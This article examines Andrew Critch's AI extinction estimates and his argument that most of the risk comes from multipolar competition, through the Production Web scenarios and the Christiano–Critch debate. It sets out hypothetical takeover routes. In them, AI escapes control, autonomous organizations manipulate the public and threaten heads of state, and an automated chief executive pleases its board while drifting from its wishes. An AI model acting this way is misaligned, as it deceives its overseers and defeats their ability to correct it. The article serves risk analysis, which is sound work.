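# Andrew Critch's estimate of AI extinction risk and his claim that most of it is multipolar

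## What Critch estimates, and how the number is made up

Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher, estimates that there is about an 85% chance that humanity will not survive the development of AI. He is chief executive of HealthcareAgents, a start-up that uses AI to research patients' health questions, and spends about a day a week as a research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. He has worked on the control of advanced AI since 2012, for part of that time at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley.

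Other people have given estimates as high as Critch's 85%, but his is unusual in where he thinks the risk comes from. He attributes most of it to competition among many AI systems, companies and states, in a world where each AI does roughly what its owner asks. Most research on AI and extinction deals with one very capable system that pursues the wrong goals. Critch and Russell (2023) objected in *TASRA*, a classification of large-scale AI risks, that this is not the only way AI could end humanity.

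Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work that people do. In a unipolar future, a single AI system or actor dominates. In a multipolar future, many AI systems, companies or states hold power and none dominates. One-to-one alignment means making one AI system do what its own user or owner wants. It doesn't require the system to protect anyone else, which is part of why Critch thinks humanity could die out even if engineers succeed at it.

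Critch describes two routes to extinction. In the first, which he calls loss of control, one of the first AGI systems escapes human control and people die out as a result. In the second, industrial dehumanization, companies automate industry step by step until the economy neither needs nor serves people, who then die from pollution, resource depletion, war, or a mix of these. By extinction he means the death of every human being. This excludes outcomes in which humanity survives but is powerless, which many of the estimates people compare with his include.

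### The figures from 2021 to 2024

In a 2021 online discussion with Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, Critch stated two probabilities as bets he would take if anyone could settle them. He would buy at 10% the claim that two or more cultures will race to the bottom this century, each gradually giving up control over its technology, ending in an extinction that nobody chose. He would sell at around 3% the claim that a single AI or actor takes over the world. This means he thought the race was at least 10% likely and the takeover at most about 3% likely. He added that both numbers had fallen considerably over the previous three years because computer scientists had begun to discuss bad outcomes more openly and governments had begun to put pressure on the industry.

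Two years later, Critch was much more pessimistic. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, Critch (2023) gave humanity about a 20% chance of surviving the next 50 years, and less than 10% without a major international effort to regulate how people use AI. He expected AGI within ten years but did not expect it to kill everyone at once. He put the chance of extinction from an out-of-control "singleton", a single AI that comes to dominate the world, at 15–25%. He had raised this estimate from 10–15% after seeing Microsoft release its AI models in a way he considered reckless. He gave about a 50% chance of extinction from multipolar effects some years after individually obedient AGI systems are running.

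Critch put survival at below 10% without regulation and at 20% overall, which implies, though he did not say so, that regulation accounts for the difference. If an adequate regulatory effort would make survival certain, the probability of such an effort must be above 11%, since 0.11 × 100% plus 0.89 × 10% is about 20%. If it would only raise survival to 50%, the probability must be above 25%. Critch called the chance of an adequate effort small, and his 80% extinction estimate already allows for that chance.

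That 80% also covers extinction from any cause. Critch wrote that AI would "probably" be a crucial component, so the figure may include a nuclear war or a pandemic that has little to do with AI. The two AI routes he named add up to 65–75%, and he didn't explain the remaining 5 to 15 points. They may represent non-AI causes or other kinds of AI disaster, or the figures may be too rough to add.

In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch (2024) gave an 85% chance that humanity does not survive the transition to advanced AI, made up of 35% for loss of control and an additional 50% for industrial dehumanization. When a reader questioned him, he put the whole 85% before 2050. The total had risen only five points since 2023, but the period it covered had shrunk from 50 years to about 25, so the later forecast is much more pessimistic than the two totals suggest.

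The latest figure from Critch that a search turns up dates from October 2024. The same 85% appears in a Doom Debates podcast episode from the following month, *Andrew Critch vs. Liron Shapira* (2024). According to the episode's description, Critch believes that humanity will avoid a runaway superintelligence and then die out slowly. This overstates his confidence, because his own numbers imply a more than one-in-three chance of the early disaster. His newest work on the subject, *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), describes five ways AI could lead to the killing of all or almost all humans but doesn't assign probabilities to them.

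### How large the multipolar majority is

| Statement | Total | Single AI or loss of control | Multipolar | Multipolar share of the two routes | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | none given | at most 3% | at least 10% | at least 77% | this century |
| May 2023 | about 80%, all causes | 15–25% | about 50% | 67–77% | 50 years |
| October 2024 | about 85% | 35% | 50% | 59% | about 25 years |

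The multipolar share of the total was 50/80, or about 62%, in 2023 and 50/85, or about 59%, in 2024. "Most" is accurate on either measure, but by a modest margin. Moving eight points from industrial dehumanization to loss of control would put loss of control ahead, and that is a small change given that Critch introduces his numbers with "around" and rounds them to the nearest five.

The margin has also shrunk, because the multipolar figure stayed at 50% while the other figure grew. Some of that growth may come from a change of definition. In 2023 Critch estimated the risk from a singleton, an AI that ends up dominating the world. In 2024 he estimated the risk that people lose control of one of the first few AGI systems in a way that leads to extinction, which could happen without that system dominating the world.

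Critch's 2024 figures give a 35% chance that an early AGI system escapes control and humanity dies out, a 50% chance of extinction through the slower route of industrial dehumanization, and a 15% chance of survival. On these figures, if the first AGI systems arrive and no such loss-of-control disaster is under way, the chance of later extinction is 50/65, or about 77%. The same calculation for 2023, treating the two routes as exclusive, gives between 59% and 67%. The slow route therefore became a smaller part of Critch's total risk, even though the chance of extinction among people who reach that stage rose.

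If engineers eliminated loss of control, and the futures they rescued then faced the same 77% risk from industrial dehumanization as the others, the total risk would fall from 85% to 77%. Eliminating industrial dehumanization instead would lower it to 35%. The assumption that rescued futures are no safer than the rest is debatable, since a world competent enough to prevent the early disaster might also handle the later one better. But the comparison shows why someone with these beliefs would start a healthcare company, in the hope of keeping an industry that serves people strong, while still spending a day or a day and a half a week on the control problem.

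### When it would happen

Critch gives separate dates for when extinction becomes unavoidable and when people die. Of the 35 points for loss of control, he places 80%, or 28 points, before 2030, meaning that some development in AI will by then have made extinction unavoidable, with everyone dead before 2040. Of the 50 points for industrial dehumanization, he places 80%, or 40 points, between 2030 and 2040, and he expects the last people to die between 2040 and 2050. An earlier wording of the post, which survives as a quotation in his reply to a reader, has 44 points instead of 40, which cannot be right because 44 is 80% of 55, not 50.

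The dated portions add up to 68 percentage points. The October 2024 post doesn't date the remaining 17 separately, but the reply that put all 85 before 2050 includes them.

Nobody can check much of this soon. Humanity's fate could be sealed without anyone noticing, so finding humanity alive and well in 2030 would be little evidence about the 28 points, though finding it alive in 2040 would be strong evidence. The earliest forecast to check is the one for AGI, which Critch gave a 20% chance of arriving in 2025 and an 80% chance of arriving before the end of 2029. He didn't define AGI in the forecast. In February 2026, organizers of an invitation-only summit on existential risk surveyed the attendees, and the respondents still placed AGI in the future, with a median date of 2033 for even odds. The survey used a demanding standard for AGI, AI able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the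 2025 economy. If 2025 also passed without AGI in Critch's sense, his numbers imply a 75% chance (60 of the remaining 80 points) that it arrives in 2026 to 2029, whereas only 22% of the respondents gave AGI an even chance or better by 2030.

### Cases that fit both routes

One reader of the post doubted that the two routes could belong to the same forecast. The reader argued that any technology strong enough to let an escaped AI kill everyone within a decade would make industrial dehumanization redundant. Even if engineers nominally solved the control problem, somebody using the same technology would kill everyone quickly, deliberately or by accident, well before the economy had squeezed people out.

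Critch replied that the 35% includes any case in which people lose control of an AGI system and die out, even if the machines complete the extinction by taking over human industries. The 50% covers only extinctions that don't follow from a loss-of-control event. He agreed with the reader about fast extinctions, and said he would expect loss of control to be the reason if everyone were dead by 2035. The 50% concerns extinctions that may become inevitable in the 2030s and take until 2050 to finish.

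The two probabilities can be added only because the rule makes the events mutually exclusive. The rule also weakens the support for Critch's thesis, because it assigns every mixed case to the smaller of the two parts. If deaths were classified by their immediate cause, industrial dehumanization would account for more than 50 percentage points.

Half of the objection still holds. Suppose a small group uses perfectly obedient AI to design and release a pathogen that kills everyone. That would involve neither losing control of an AGI system nor an industry slowly abandoning its human customers. But 35, 50 and the 15 points for survival add up to 100, so this kind of catastrophe either has a negligible probability or is included in one of the other figures without being mentioned. Wars could perhaps count as industrial dehumanization, where Critch lists armed conflict among the causes of death,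 but a terrorist attack fits less well.

Critch and Tsimerman later included such cases in a scheme of five classes: unintended extinction, and deliberate killing by states, by institutions, by individuals and by AI itself. Unintended extinction corresponds roughly to industrial dehumanization, and killing by AI corresponds roughly to loss of control. The 2024 percentages cannot be carried over to this scheme, because killing by states, institutions or individuals is not a separate item in the 2024 sum and because the two schemes treat overlaps differently. The later scheme puts a scenario that fits several classes into the earliest on the list, which begins with unintended extinction, whereas in 2024 loss of control took precedence.

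### How much weight the numbers can bear

Critch has not published a model that readers could use to derive the 35% or the 50%. He bases his AGI dates on years of AI research and more than a decade of "private forecasting practice" that he says he cannot convey in a blog post, and he does not expect debate to change his mind about them. Outsiders cannot check his private forecasting record. He does give reasons for his estimate of industrial dehumanization, mainly that he expects between 1% and 10% of people to go along with the replacement of humanity by machines, an attitude he calls successionism, and to gain power by doing so. But he gives no calculation that leads from that range to 50%. He also asks readers to treat the 85% as a forecast he would like them to change, so it is partly a prediction about what people will fail to do.

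Critch's estimate is high even among people who work on AI risk. In the February 2026 survey, the 59 respondents who agreed to publication gave a median probability of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Half of the answers were between 14% and 50%, the full range was 5% to 95%, and nine people answered 70% or more. Critch's 85% is in the range of those nine answers, and it is for a narrower outcome over a period about a third as long. One respondent put the probability of extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

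The survey is biased toward concern, since people who think the risk negligible seldom attend such a meeting. Critics argued that the organizers had also drawn heavily on one circle of like-minded people, and the groups outside that circle included a loose camp that studies failures among many AI agents and institutions. That camp's views are the closest to Critch's, so the survey may undercount people who agree with him. An earlier forecasting tournament asked specialists and people with strong prediction records how likely AI was to cause extinction by 2100. Their answers varied far more than the survey's. Excluding answers of zero, the 5th percentile was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%.

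Critch's estimate differs from others' partly because people disagree about how likely humans are to die out after losing power, which the total estimates don't show. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guesses that an AI takeover would lead to literal human extinction with a probability of about 25%. At that rate, even if a takeover were certain, the risk of extinction would be lower than the 35% Critch assigns to loss of control alone.

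David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who formerly led a team at the AI company Anthropic, gives the estimate closest to Critch's in both size and reasoning. In an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he put the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80% and argued that people could gradually lose control of the future even if AI systems faithfully follow their operators' goals. Doom here means the destruction of much of what humanity values, which could happen without human extinction. Duvenaud's view therefore supports Critch's account of the mechanism more than his estimate of extinction risk.

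Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, puts his own estimate at 10–20%, but he told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) quoted the remark beside estimates as high as 99.99% and noted that some of the people behind them mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilization or a loss of control over society. Hinton's criticism applies equally to Critch's 85%. It applies less to the reasoning behind the 50 points, which is a claim about what competing companies and states would do with obedient machines. Other researchers have disputed that claim without settling on a probability.

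## How humanity could die out without a rogue AI

Critch made the argument behind his 50 points for industrial dehumanization before he gave that estimate, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), a post of short stories with commentary. In the stories, humanity dies out because of AI, but no single person, company or machine is the cause.

A robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP, is a process among many agents, such as people, companies, states or AI systems, that tends to keep going whichever agent carries out each step. Critch's everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one of them, the others keep walking and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because whoever is in front picks the route, and the people in front can change several times without affecting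 where the group ends up. Someone who wanted to keep one member of the group away from the restaurant might find it easier to talk everyone out of going.

Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch develop the concept of agent-agnosticism, explains it in economic terms. Roles such as producer and consumer, and market features such as monopolies, unions and regulation, explain the outcome better than the decisions of particular firms do.

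The walkers all want to reach the restaurant, whereas none of the companies in Critch's stories sets out to end humanity. Something other than agreement has to keep the process on course, and Critch suggests a control loop, a feedback mechanism that corrects deviations as a thermostat corrects a room's temperature. In most of his stories the loop is competition. A firm that keeps its human managers while its rivals switch to faster software loses orders, then either shrinks or switches too. Either way, automated firms gain market share. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same argument about today's AI agents, and adds that markets do little to check the trend because companies barely consider losses such as the dignity of work when they assess their risks.

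If Critch is right about the loop, aligning or shutting down one AI system might change very little. If a government closed the most automated steelmaker, its customers would buy from the next most automated one. An owner who ordered its AI to keep human staff at any cost would lose business to owners who gave no such order. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) had already described this pattern as "structural risk". They argued that in many situations a change in one agent's behavior barely changes the level of risk, and that, as with an avalanche, it can be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. Critch credits them and says he adds attention to control loops and to how easily agents can swap roles.

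### The Production Web

In the post's main story, the Production Web, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and competing companies use it to build management software. The software analyzes a firm's cash flows, workflows and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find they can let it direct their staff, and it soon does the work of some chief executives. Firms that don't adopt it fall behind.

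The most automated firms also negotiate fastest, so they increasingly trade with one another. They include companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, and a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can build almost anything given materials, a site and electricity. One company develops software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots take over nearly all the jobs at these firms, and the employees leave with generous retirement packages. The firms can now get everything they need from one another.

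At this stage most people are better off because goods are plentiful and very cheap, but oversight is failing. Banks with human staff are too slow for the automated firms, so the firms start paying each other in digital currencies, which leaves auditors with no trail of transactions to follow. Courts judge antitrust cases by consumer welfare, and they can't find a legal harm because consumers appear to be doing well. Even the companies' own boards can't tell whether the firms are serving people or merely appeasing them.

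By the time people agree that the firms' objectives conflict with human survival, they depend on the firms for basic needs and cannot shut down their well-defended facilities. The firms, which no longer need human goodwill, gradually use up or destroy the arable land, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen that people need but machines don't.

The idea of a closed loop of companies comes from Scott Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (2016), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex. In his simplest example, one company turns steel into mining robots and another uses mining robots to produce steel. The two could trade forever even if nobody else wanted either product. Alexander doubted that a real economy would end up this way, because the first companies exist to sell to people, later ones exist to sell to those companies, and nobody has a reason to finance a loop that serves no one. People would also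 remain the ultimate shareholders. But he thought a loop could still form by accident, or that small mismatches between each company and the one it supplies could add up over a chain of a hundred companies, leaving the last very far from any human purpose.

Critch's story answers the point about financing, because nobody has to plan or pay for the closed loop. It forms as a by-product of each firm picking the fastest supplier. The story doesn't explain why human shareholders would accept the result.

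*ARCHES*, or *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), argues that once companies can sustain and expand an economy without people, humanity has nothing to trade and so loses its leverage over them. The companies' consumption and waste would then endanger humans by default, unless the leading companies coordinated to protect people for reasons unrelated to what people produce. In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell compare this to an algal bloom, which lives on sunlight and materials from the sea and can poison swimmers as a side effect.

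*TASRA* retells the Production Web with a less certain ending, in which people have to decide when and how to shut the companies down by force. At best they succeed but endure decades of economic dislocation, possibly with famine, and at worst they fight a war against the automated companies or die before they can organize a defense. Since people can survive these events in poverty, the story better supports the claim that they would lose control of the economy than the claim that they would all die.

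The closest real event that Critch and Russell cite is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. No one company was responsible. People were able to reverse the damage afterward, which they can't do in the Production Web.

### Four versions of the story

Critch tells the Production Web four times in the 2021 post, changing who does what and when.

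| Version | What happens differently | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Software replaces managers first and engineers later. Firms bypass banks by using digital currencies. | Years |
| 1b | Software replaces engineers first and managers later. | Years |
| 1c | Some banks automate instead of losing the firms' business, and regulators demand detailed reports. | Years |
| 1d | Autonomous organizations, which are programs that make deals without human managers, spread through the economy. | Months |

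In all four scenarios, automation increases, human control declines and people die of the same shortages. Critch uses this comparison to argue that the outcome is robust to changes in the details. Competition rewards faster production whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first, and whether banks automate or lose their customers to an automated alternative.

Regulators resist more in 1c by requiring companies to report how their spending will benefit society. But some countries loosen their rules to attract automated firms and their economies boom, so stricter countries either follow or lose influence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) later retells the story and adds that countries want these firms because they bring in a lot of revenue and don't need schools or hospitals. Some citizens in 1c ask their governments to shut the companies down, but the governments see no way to do it without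 a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

The four versions illustrate robustness but do not demonstrate it, because one author wrote them all, chose which details to vary, and gave them nearly the same last sentence. A test would need a model or a set of historical cases that could end differently. Critch varies the order of automation, the role of the banks and the speed, but always assumes that competition defeats every attempt at restraint. He writes that it doesn't matter how or when governments and banks fall behind the companies, only that they eventually do. Anyone who thinks governments could keep up would dispute this, and it would be just as easy to write a fifth version in which a few large states agree on limits and enforce them.

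A reviewer who assigned the post to everyone they mentored raised a related objection, that almost all the scenarios assume a large part of the economy always can and does make the most efficient change. In reality, big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can turn against automation. The reviewer expected that more work on the scenarios could deal with most of these factors. These factors may be a bigger problem for Critch's dates than for his mechanism, because a slow control loop still pushes in the same direction but gives people more time to intervene.

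The fast version, 1d, has another weakness. A company releases free bargaining software to promote its new digital currency, and developers use it to create autonomous organizations. Five exist by day 30 and dozens by day 60. By day 150 they have deals with almost every major company, partly because they run anonymous news sites that leak true information to weaken firms' bargaining positions. They win over the public with free houses and food. Lethal drones visit some heads of state to pressure them to give up their nuclear weapons. In the second year, three of the organizations begin covering the Earth with factories that each build five more factories a day. At that rate, one factory would have nearly ten million tenth-generation descendants after ten days.

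The story is multipolar because it involves several organizations and none of them rules alone. But its programs manipulate the public and threaten heads of state, which makes them rogue AI in any ordinary sense. In 2024 Critch adopted a rule that counts mixed cases as loss of control, so much of this story would probably count toward the 35 points for loss of control rather than the 50 for industrial dehumanization. The slower versions are better examples of what he means by industrial dehumanization.

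### Two explanations, and a war by false alarm

Critch describes the cause of such an extinction in two ways. In the first description, many agents destroy humanity together, each playing a significant part but none bearing the main responsibility. This suggests giving all the agents strong preferences against human marginalization and extinction. In the second, competitive pressure to produce more causes people to lose control of the world and then die out. This suggests reducing the pressure to a tolerable level and introducing demonstrably more cooperative ways for companies to interact.

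Critch considers the descriptions compatible, in the way that chemistry and biology both describe the human body, and thinks both remedies are arguably necessary. He also admits that someone still has to work out what level of competition is tolerable in any given industry. On his account of the control loop, though, better preferences would help only if nearly every agent had them, because firms without them would take business from the rest.

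In his other main example, the Flash War, two countries each build AI that monitors the other's weapons, hoping to deter an attack. In one version, each country sets its system to respond to any perceived attack by annihilating the enemy and its allies. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. In the other, human officers watch the system's output, with public orders to retaliate in the same way, and a false alarm leads to the same war. Critch accepts that one could call this an accident and that more reliable detectors would make it less likely. But a false alarm can kill everyone only because both countries have already committed themselves to annihilation, and that commitment is the process the two versions share.

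Replacing the officers with machines matters more than the two stories suggest, since an officer who doubts an alarm can hesitate or refuse. Critch notes that slower wars give peacemakers more chances to intervene, though he thinks a slow war could also end in extinction if both sides kept building robots to kill each other's citizens. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe a less direct danger. AI that could track hidden missiles and submarines might make a country fear losing its ability to strike back, and lead even a defensively minded government to escalate first. The resulting war might not involve AI weapons.

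### The machine economy and the people who accept it

The 2021 stories partly depend on machines that don't do what people want. Each company's real objective is a large network of learned parameters that nobody can read, and it conflicts with human survival. By October 2024 Critch had an explanation of how humanity could die out even if the machines obey. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* he separates the machine economy, the industries needed to build and maintain machines, from the human economy, the industries that serve people and not machines. The machine economy includes mining, materials, real estate, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight. The human economy includes health care, agriculture, education, entertainment and care for the environment.

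The boundary is blurry, since people also live in buildings and use electricity. Critch's concern is that machines could keep the first set of industries running after the farms and hospitals had closed. Industrial dehumanization can happen even with obedient AI if the people giving the orders don't mind it.

Critch calls people successionists if they foresee that machines will cause human extinction within our lifetimes and accept it. Some of them, he writes, care more about their own goals or their group's than about humanity. Others think humanity deserves punishment for harming the environment or other species, or would sacrifice it for a transhumanist future. Still others see AI systems as humanity's children, or love an AI partner enough to find the sacrifice beautiful. People with these different motives can work together without discussing them.

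His list also includes people fixated on short-term goals, like oil executives who ignore global warming. They don't clearly fit the definition, because someone who never thinks about the long-term result hasn't accepted it. Including them makes it much easier to believe that successionists make up 1–10% of humanity, as Critch expects, but the term "successionist" then covers ordinary carelessness as well as a willingness to see everyone die.

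In the 2021 stories, competition alone produces an outcome that nobody wants. The 2024 account instead relies on a minority, the successionists, who accept that outcome. The two accounts fit together if competition rewards the owners who are willing to automate furthest, since successionists would have the fewest reasons to stop. That would explain how a minority could gain power, but not how they could keep it when most people had strong reasons to take it away.

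After talking to hundreds of colleagues in AI, Critch thinks that more than 1% of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10%, feel okay about causing human extinction in the service of other goals. Many of them told him that humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive and that AI should replace it. His colleagues may not be typical of AI developers, and someone who says this in conversation might not act on it. Still, a small number of such developers could matter a great deal in the right jobs.

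More recent reporting shows that some people in the industry hold this attitude, but not how many. *The people who want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an event for people who believe AI should replace humanity even if humans go extinct. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, though attending doesn't prove they agreed.

A much larger figure has circulated since late 2026. According to Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo estimates that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handing control of humanity's future to AI. Support for such a handover is different from successionism. In *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), a developer at a large AI company says that permanent rule by a benevolent AI isn't his preferred outcome, but is much better than his greatest fear, that everyone might die.

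## Whether AI that serves its owners would prevent this

The machines in the Production Web end up killing their owners. Paul Christiano objected in 2021 that this means the machines were never doing what their owners wanted. He made the objection in the comments on *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021.

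Christiano accepted much of the story's economics, in which competition pushes firms to automate, trade with one another and reinvest nearly everything. But this explains how firms make money, not what they do with it. A fully automated firm that served its shareholders could grow about as fast as one that didn't, and still pay out when they asked. Christiano asked at which step the firm stops serving them. If food and oxygen ran short, such a firm would presumably work as hard to secure them as the firms in the story work to build factories.

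Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, had the same reaction. In her view, the management software fails its own users, which alignment researchers already try to prevent. But she saw two problems that arise only with many AI systems. Systems serving different users might compete until all the users are worse off. Well-behaved systems might also have to compete with badly behaved ones already on the market, in which case making them safe must not reduce their performance much.

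Another reader doubted that firms serve their shareholders even now. Someone who owns shares in a company that poisons their town can be worse off overall even if the shares rise. An AI that raised the share price could therefore harm the owners, though it would then be serving the company's target rather than what the owners want.

### The automated chief executive

Critch replied with the example of an automated chief executive. At first it meets its board regularly, and the directors correct it when its decisions drift from their wishes. But the meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to act without meeting first. The chief executive may warn the directors that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, but they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they don't reach an agreement, and Critch cites antitrust law as one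 obstacle.

A game with two companies shows the logic. The payoffs are invented for illustration, and the first number in each pair is company A's.

| | B keeps its checks | B drops its checks |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its checks | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A drops its checks | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps its checks, A gets 3 by keeping its own and 4 by dropping them. If B drops its checks, A gets 1 by keeping its own and 2 by dropping them. Dropping them is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both companies drop their checks and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping them. An AI that cared only about A's board would still recommend dropping the checks.

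An AI that serves its owners could also recommend a way out. Suppose the companies sign a contract with a penalty of 1.5 for dropping checks. A company that drops them now gets 2.5 if the other keeps its checks and 0.5 if it doesn't, so keeping them is better in both cases. Kosoy argued that owners could ask their AI to design this kind of cooperation, and that AI systems would have reason to become more cooperative if they saw even a small chance of their rivals doing the same. For example, a company could adopt the rule of keeping its checks only if it can confirm that its rival is keeping them too. It would then do no worse than if it always dropped them when facing a rival that always does, and it would get 3 instead of 2 when facing a rival with the same rule. But companies would need a reliable way to inspect each other's systems.

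In 2023, a reader of Critch's *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* also suggested asking safe AGI systems to solve the bargaining problem, but added that this would fail if the systems were bad at such problems, which are partly philosophical. A commenter in 2021 had described how such incompetence could lead to war if obedient military AI, less competent than its commanders believed, persuaded them in good faith to make hair-trigger threats. Carl Shulman replied that leaders were unlikely to hand over such decisions completely and irreversibly to systems that incompetent, and that AI powerful enough for the job should be able to forecast the danger.

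In these payoffs, the worst outcome is also merely disappointing. If the directors of both companies would die when both dropped their checks, each 2 in the table would become something like −100. A company whose rival had dropped its checks would then do better to keep its own and accept 1. The original dilemma would return if there were a thousand companies, because one company's choice would hardly affect whether the disaster happened. It would also return if the directors didn't believe the warning. Critch's argument is therefore strongest when there are many competitors or foresight is poor, and honest AI advisers would improve foresight. Shulman's separate argument that a few major powers could stop the race depends on there being few competitors.

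### Alignment as a matter of degree

Christiano disagreed that the automated chief executive was aligned. He said a system that keeps its board happy with each decision while drifting from what the board really wants is "a paradigm example of being misaligned". He said the same of a system that behaves well only when someone can check, while understanding that its actions will lead to its owner's death.

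Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree, which research can improve without making it perfect. He warned against treating numbers close to 1 as if they were 1. Raised to the millionth power, 1 is still 1, but 0.9999 is almost zero, about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. For the automated chief executive, this would mean that each of a million decisions has a 99.99% chance of being acceptable, and that one unacceptable decision is enough to ruin everything.

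The calculation assumes that errors occur independently and that nobody can undo them. If reviewers caught and reversed all but one in 10,000 errors, the chance of making a million decisions without a lasting error would be about 99%. If errors shared a cause, fixing it would remove many at once. So the example mainly shows the value of checks, which the boards in Critch's story give up.

One reader suggested another way for a small flaw to cause a disaster. In the reader's example, two AI systems each give 90% of their weight to human values and 10% to controlling resources. If they can reach only outcomes that neither could improve by changing its own behavior alone, they might fight over resources until the Earth is uninhabitable. But the reader also thought that a system that planned by predicting what its overseers would approve of would avoid such a fight, and that systems that bargain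 badly would probably also be bad at gaining resources.

Another reader guessed that Critch and Christiano had different kinds of checks in mind. A system is only slightly misaligned if one team can correct it in a couple of days, and severely misaligned if correcting it takes much of the effort that went into training it. Christiano may expect checks to become harder as AI improves, while Critch may expect them to stay easy but become too slow for the market.

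Critch and Christiano disagree about whether better alignment technology would prevent the outcome or whether boards would give up its benefits to keep pace with rivals. The dispute is not just over the word "misaligned", since Critch was willing to apply it to the firms in his story. Christiano has the stronger case where an AI knowingly destroys the air its owners breathe. Critch has the stronger case where owners knowingly accept AI that follows their wishes less closely, or where most of the harm falls on other people.

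### What it costs to keep human values

Even with perfectly obedient AI, owners who spend money on human welfare could lose ground to owners who reinvest everything. Christiano thought this would happen very slowly. In his example, a person who saves 95% when the average is 99% loses about half of their share of the world by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold.

The exact loss depends on the model. If people save from a continuous income, their wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income they save. While the economy grows by a factor of 10⁴, the person's wealth grows by a factor of 10 to the power of 4 × 0.95/0.99, or about 6,900. That leaves the person with about 69% of their original share.

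Suppose instead that everyone's wealth doubles each period, after which the average owner keeps 99% of their total wealth and the person keeps 95%. The economy grows by a factor of 1.98 per period and takes about 13.5 periods to grow 10,000-fold. By then the person has (0.95/0.99)^13.5, or about 57%, of their original share.

In both models, the person loses some influence but becomes thousands of times richer, which supports Christiano's point. The savings rates matter more than the choice of model. Christiano put today's global savings rate at 25% and said power-seeking groups would save closer to 100%. In the continuous-income model, someone who kept saving 25% while the rest of the economy reinvested everything would become only ten times richer as the economy grew 10,000-fold, and would keep a thousandth of their original share.

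People could avoid this by letting their spending grow more slowly than their income. Christiano argued that a society could give everyone rapidly rising living standards using a small fraction of its initial wealth. But people would have to choose to save the rest, and saving wouldn't help anyone who owns nothing to begin with. Taxes could help them, and he noted that taxes usually move far more than these amounts from high savers to low savers. He thought competition was more likely to do harm through war, or through a race for resources in space without secure property rights.

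Critch agreed that supporting humans would take few resources in the long run. He worried about the early years, when groups that care only about power might quickly overtake everyone else because nobody had made a deal to stop them.

### Why power-seekers would win

Critch illustrated the danger with two cultures that both want to preserve human values. In one of them, a subculture starts to put business efficiency ahead of those values, using AI that does what its members want. The subculture makes its culture more productive, but each gain is too small to alarm regulators. Eventually the other culture feels threatened and lets a similar subculture grow. By then, the leaders of the first culture are too weak to suppress their own subculture. Power passes to people who don't care enough about human survival, an idea Critch later developed into his account of successionism.

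Christiano asked why these people would outcompete others who care about human welfare but still invest to gain influence. Critch answered that the easiest way to gain influence would often be to invest in the power-seekers or copy them. People who share one simple goal might also work together more easily. Christiano had mentioned a similar idea from Wei Dai, a writer on AI risk, that groups with unified values might coordinate better than groups with mixed ones.

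Christiano didn't think this matched the Production Web, where firms compete for profit. He considered a case in which American and Chinese makers of the same product cooperate better than their two countries do. An American firm that gave its methods to Chinese rivals for free would lose out to one that sold them, and selling them for as much as possible would also benefit the United States. He asked for a concrete example of cooperation that would let such firms overwhelm the societies that created them.

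Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other lower prices, because automated companies would be better negotiators. Such a deal can benefit both companies, but companies whose owners care about people could make the same deal. He gave no example of cooperation that would favor only the power-seekers, and said he planned to address the main confusions in a new post.

### How institutions could stop needing people

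*Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), by Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud, David Krueger and others, gives a fuller account of how people could lose influence. Krueger also wrote *ARCHES* with Critch. *ARCHES* argued that people lose their leverage over companies that no longer need them, and the later paper applies similar reasoning to governments, which now depend on people to pay taxes and staff offices and armies. A state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, much as a state that lives on oil revenue can ignore its citizens today.

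The losses could reinforce each other. Companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to shape politics and culture, and people with less political power would find it harder to restrain those companies. This could happen even if each AI system obeyed its operator throughout.

This argument partly answers Christiano's question about shareholders. Shareholders control their firms because states enforce property rights, and a state that no longer needed its citizens might stop protecting their property. The argument is more convincing for workers, who lose their bargaining power as soon as employers can replace them, than for owners, who still have a legal claim on the profits. Its predicted outcome is also a permanent loss of human influence, which does not necessarily mean extinction.

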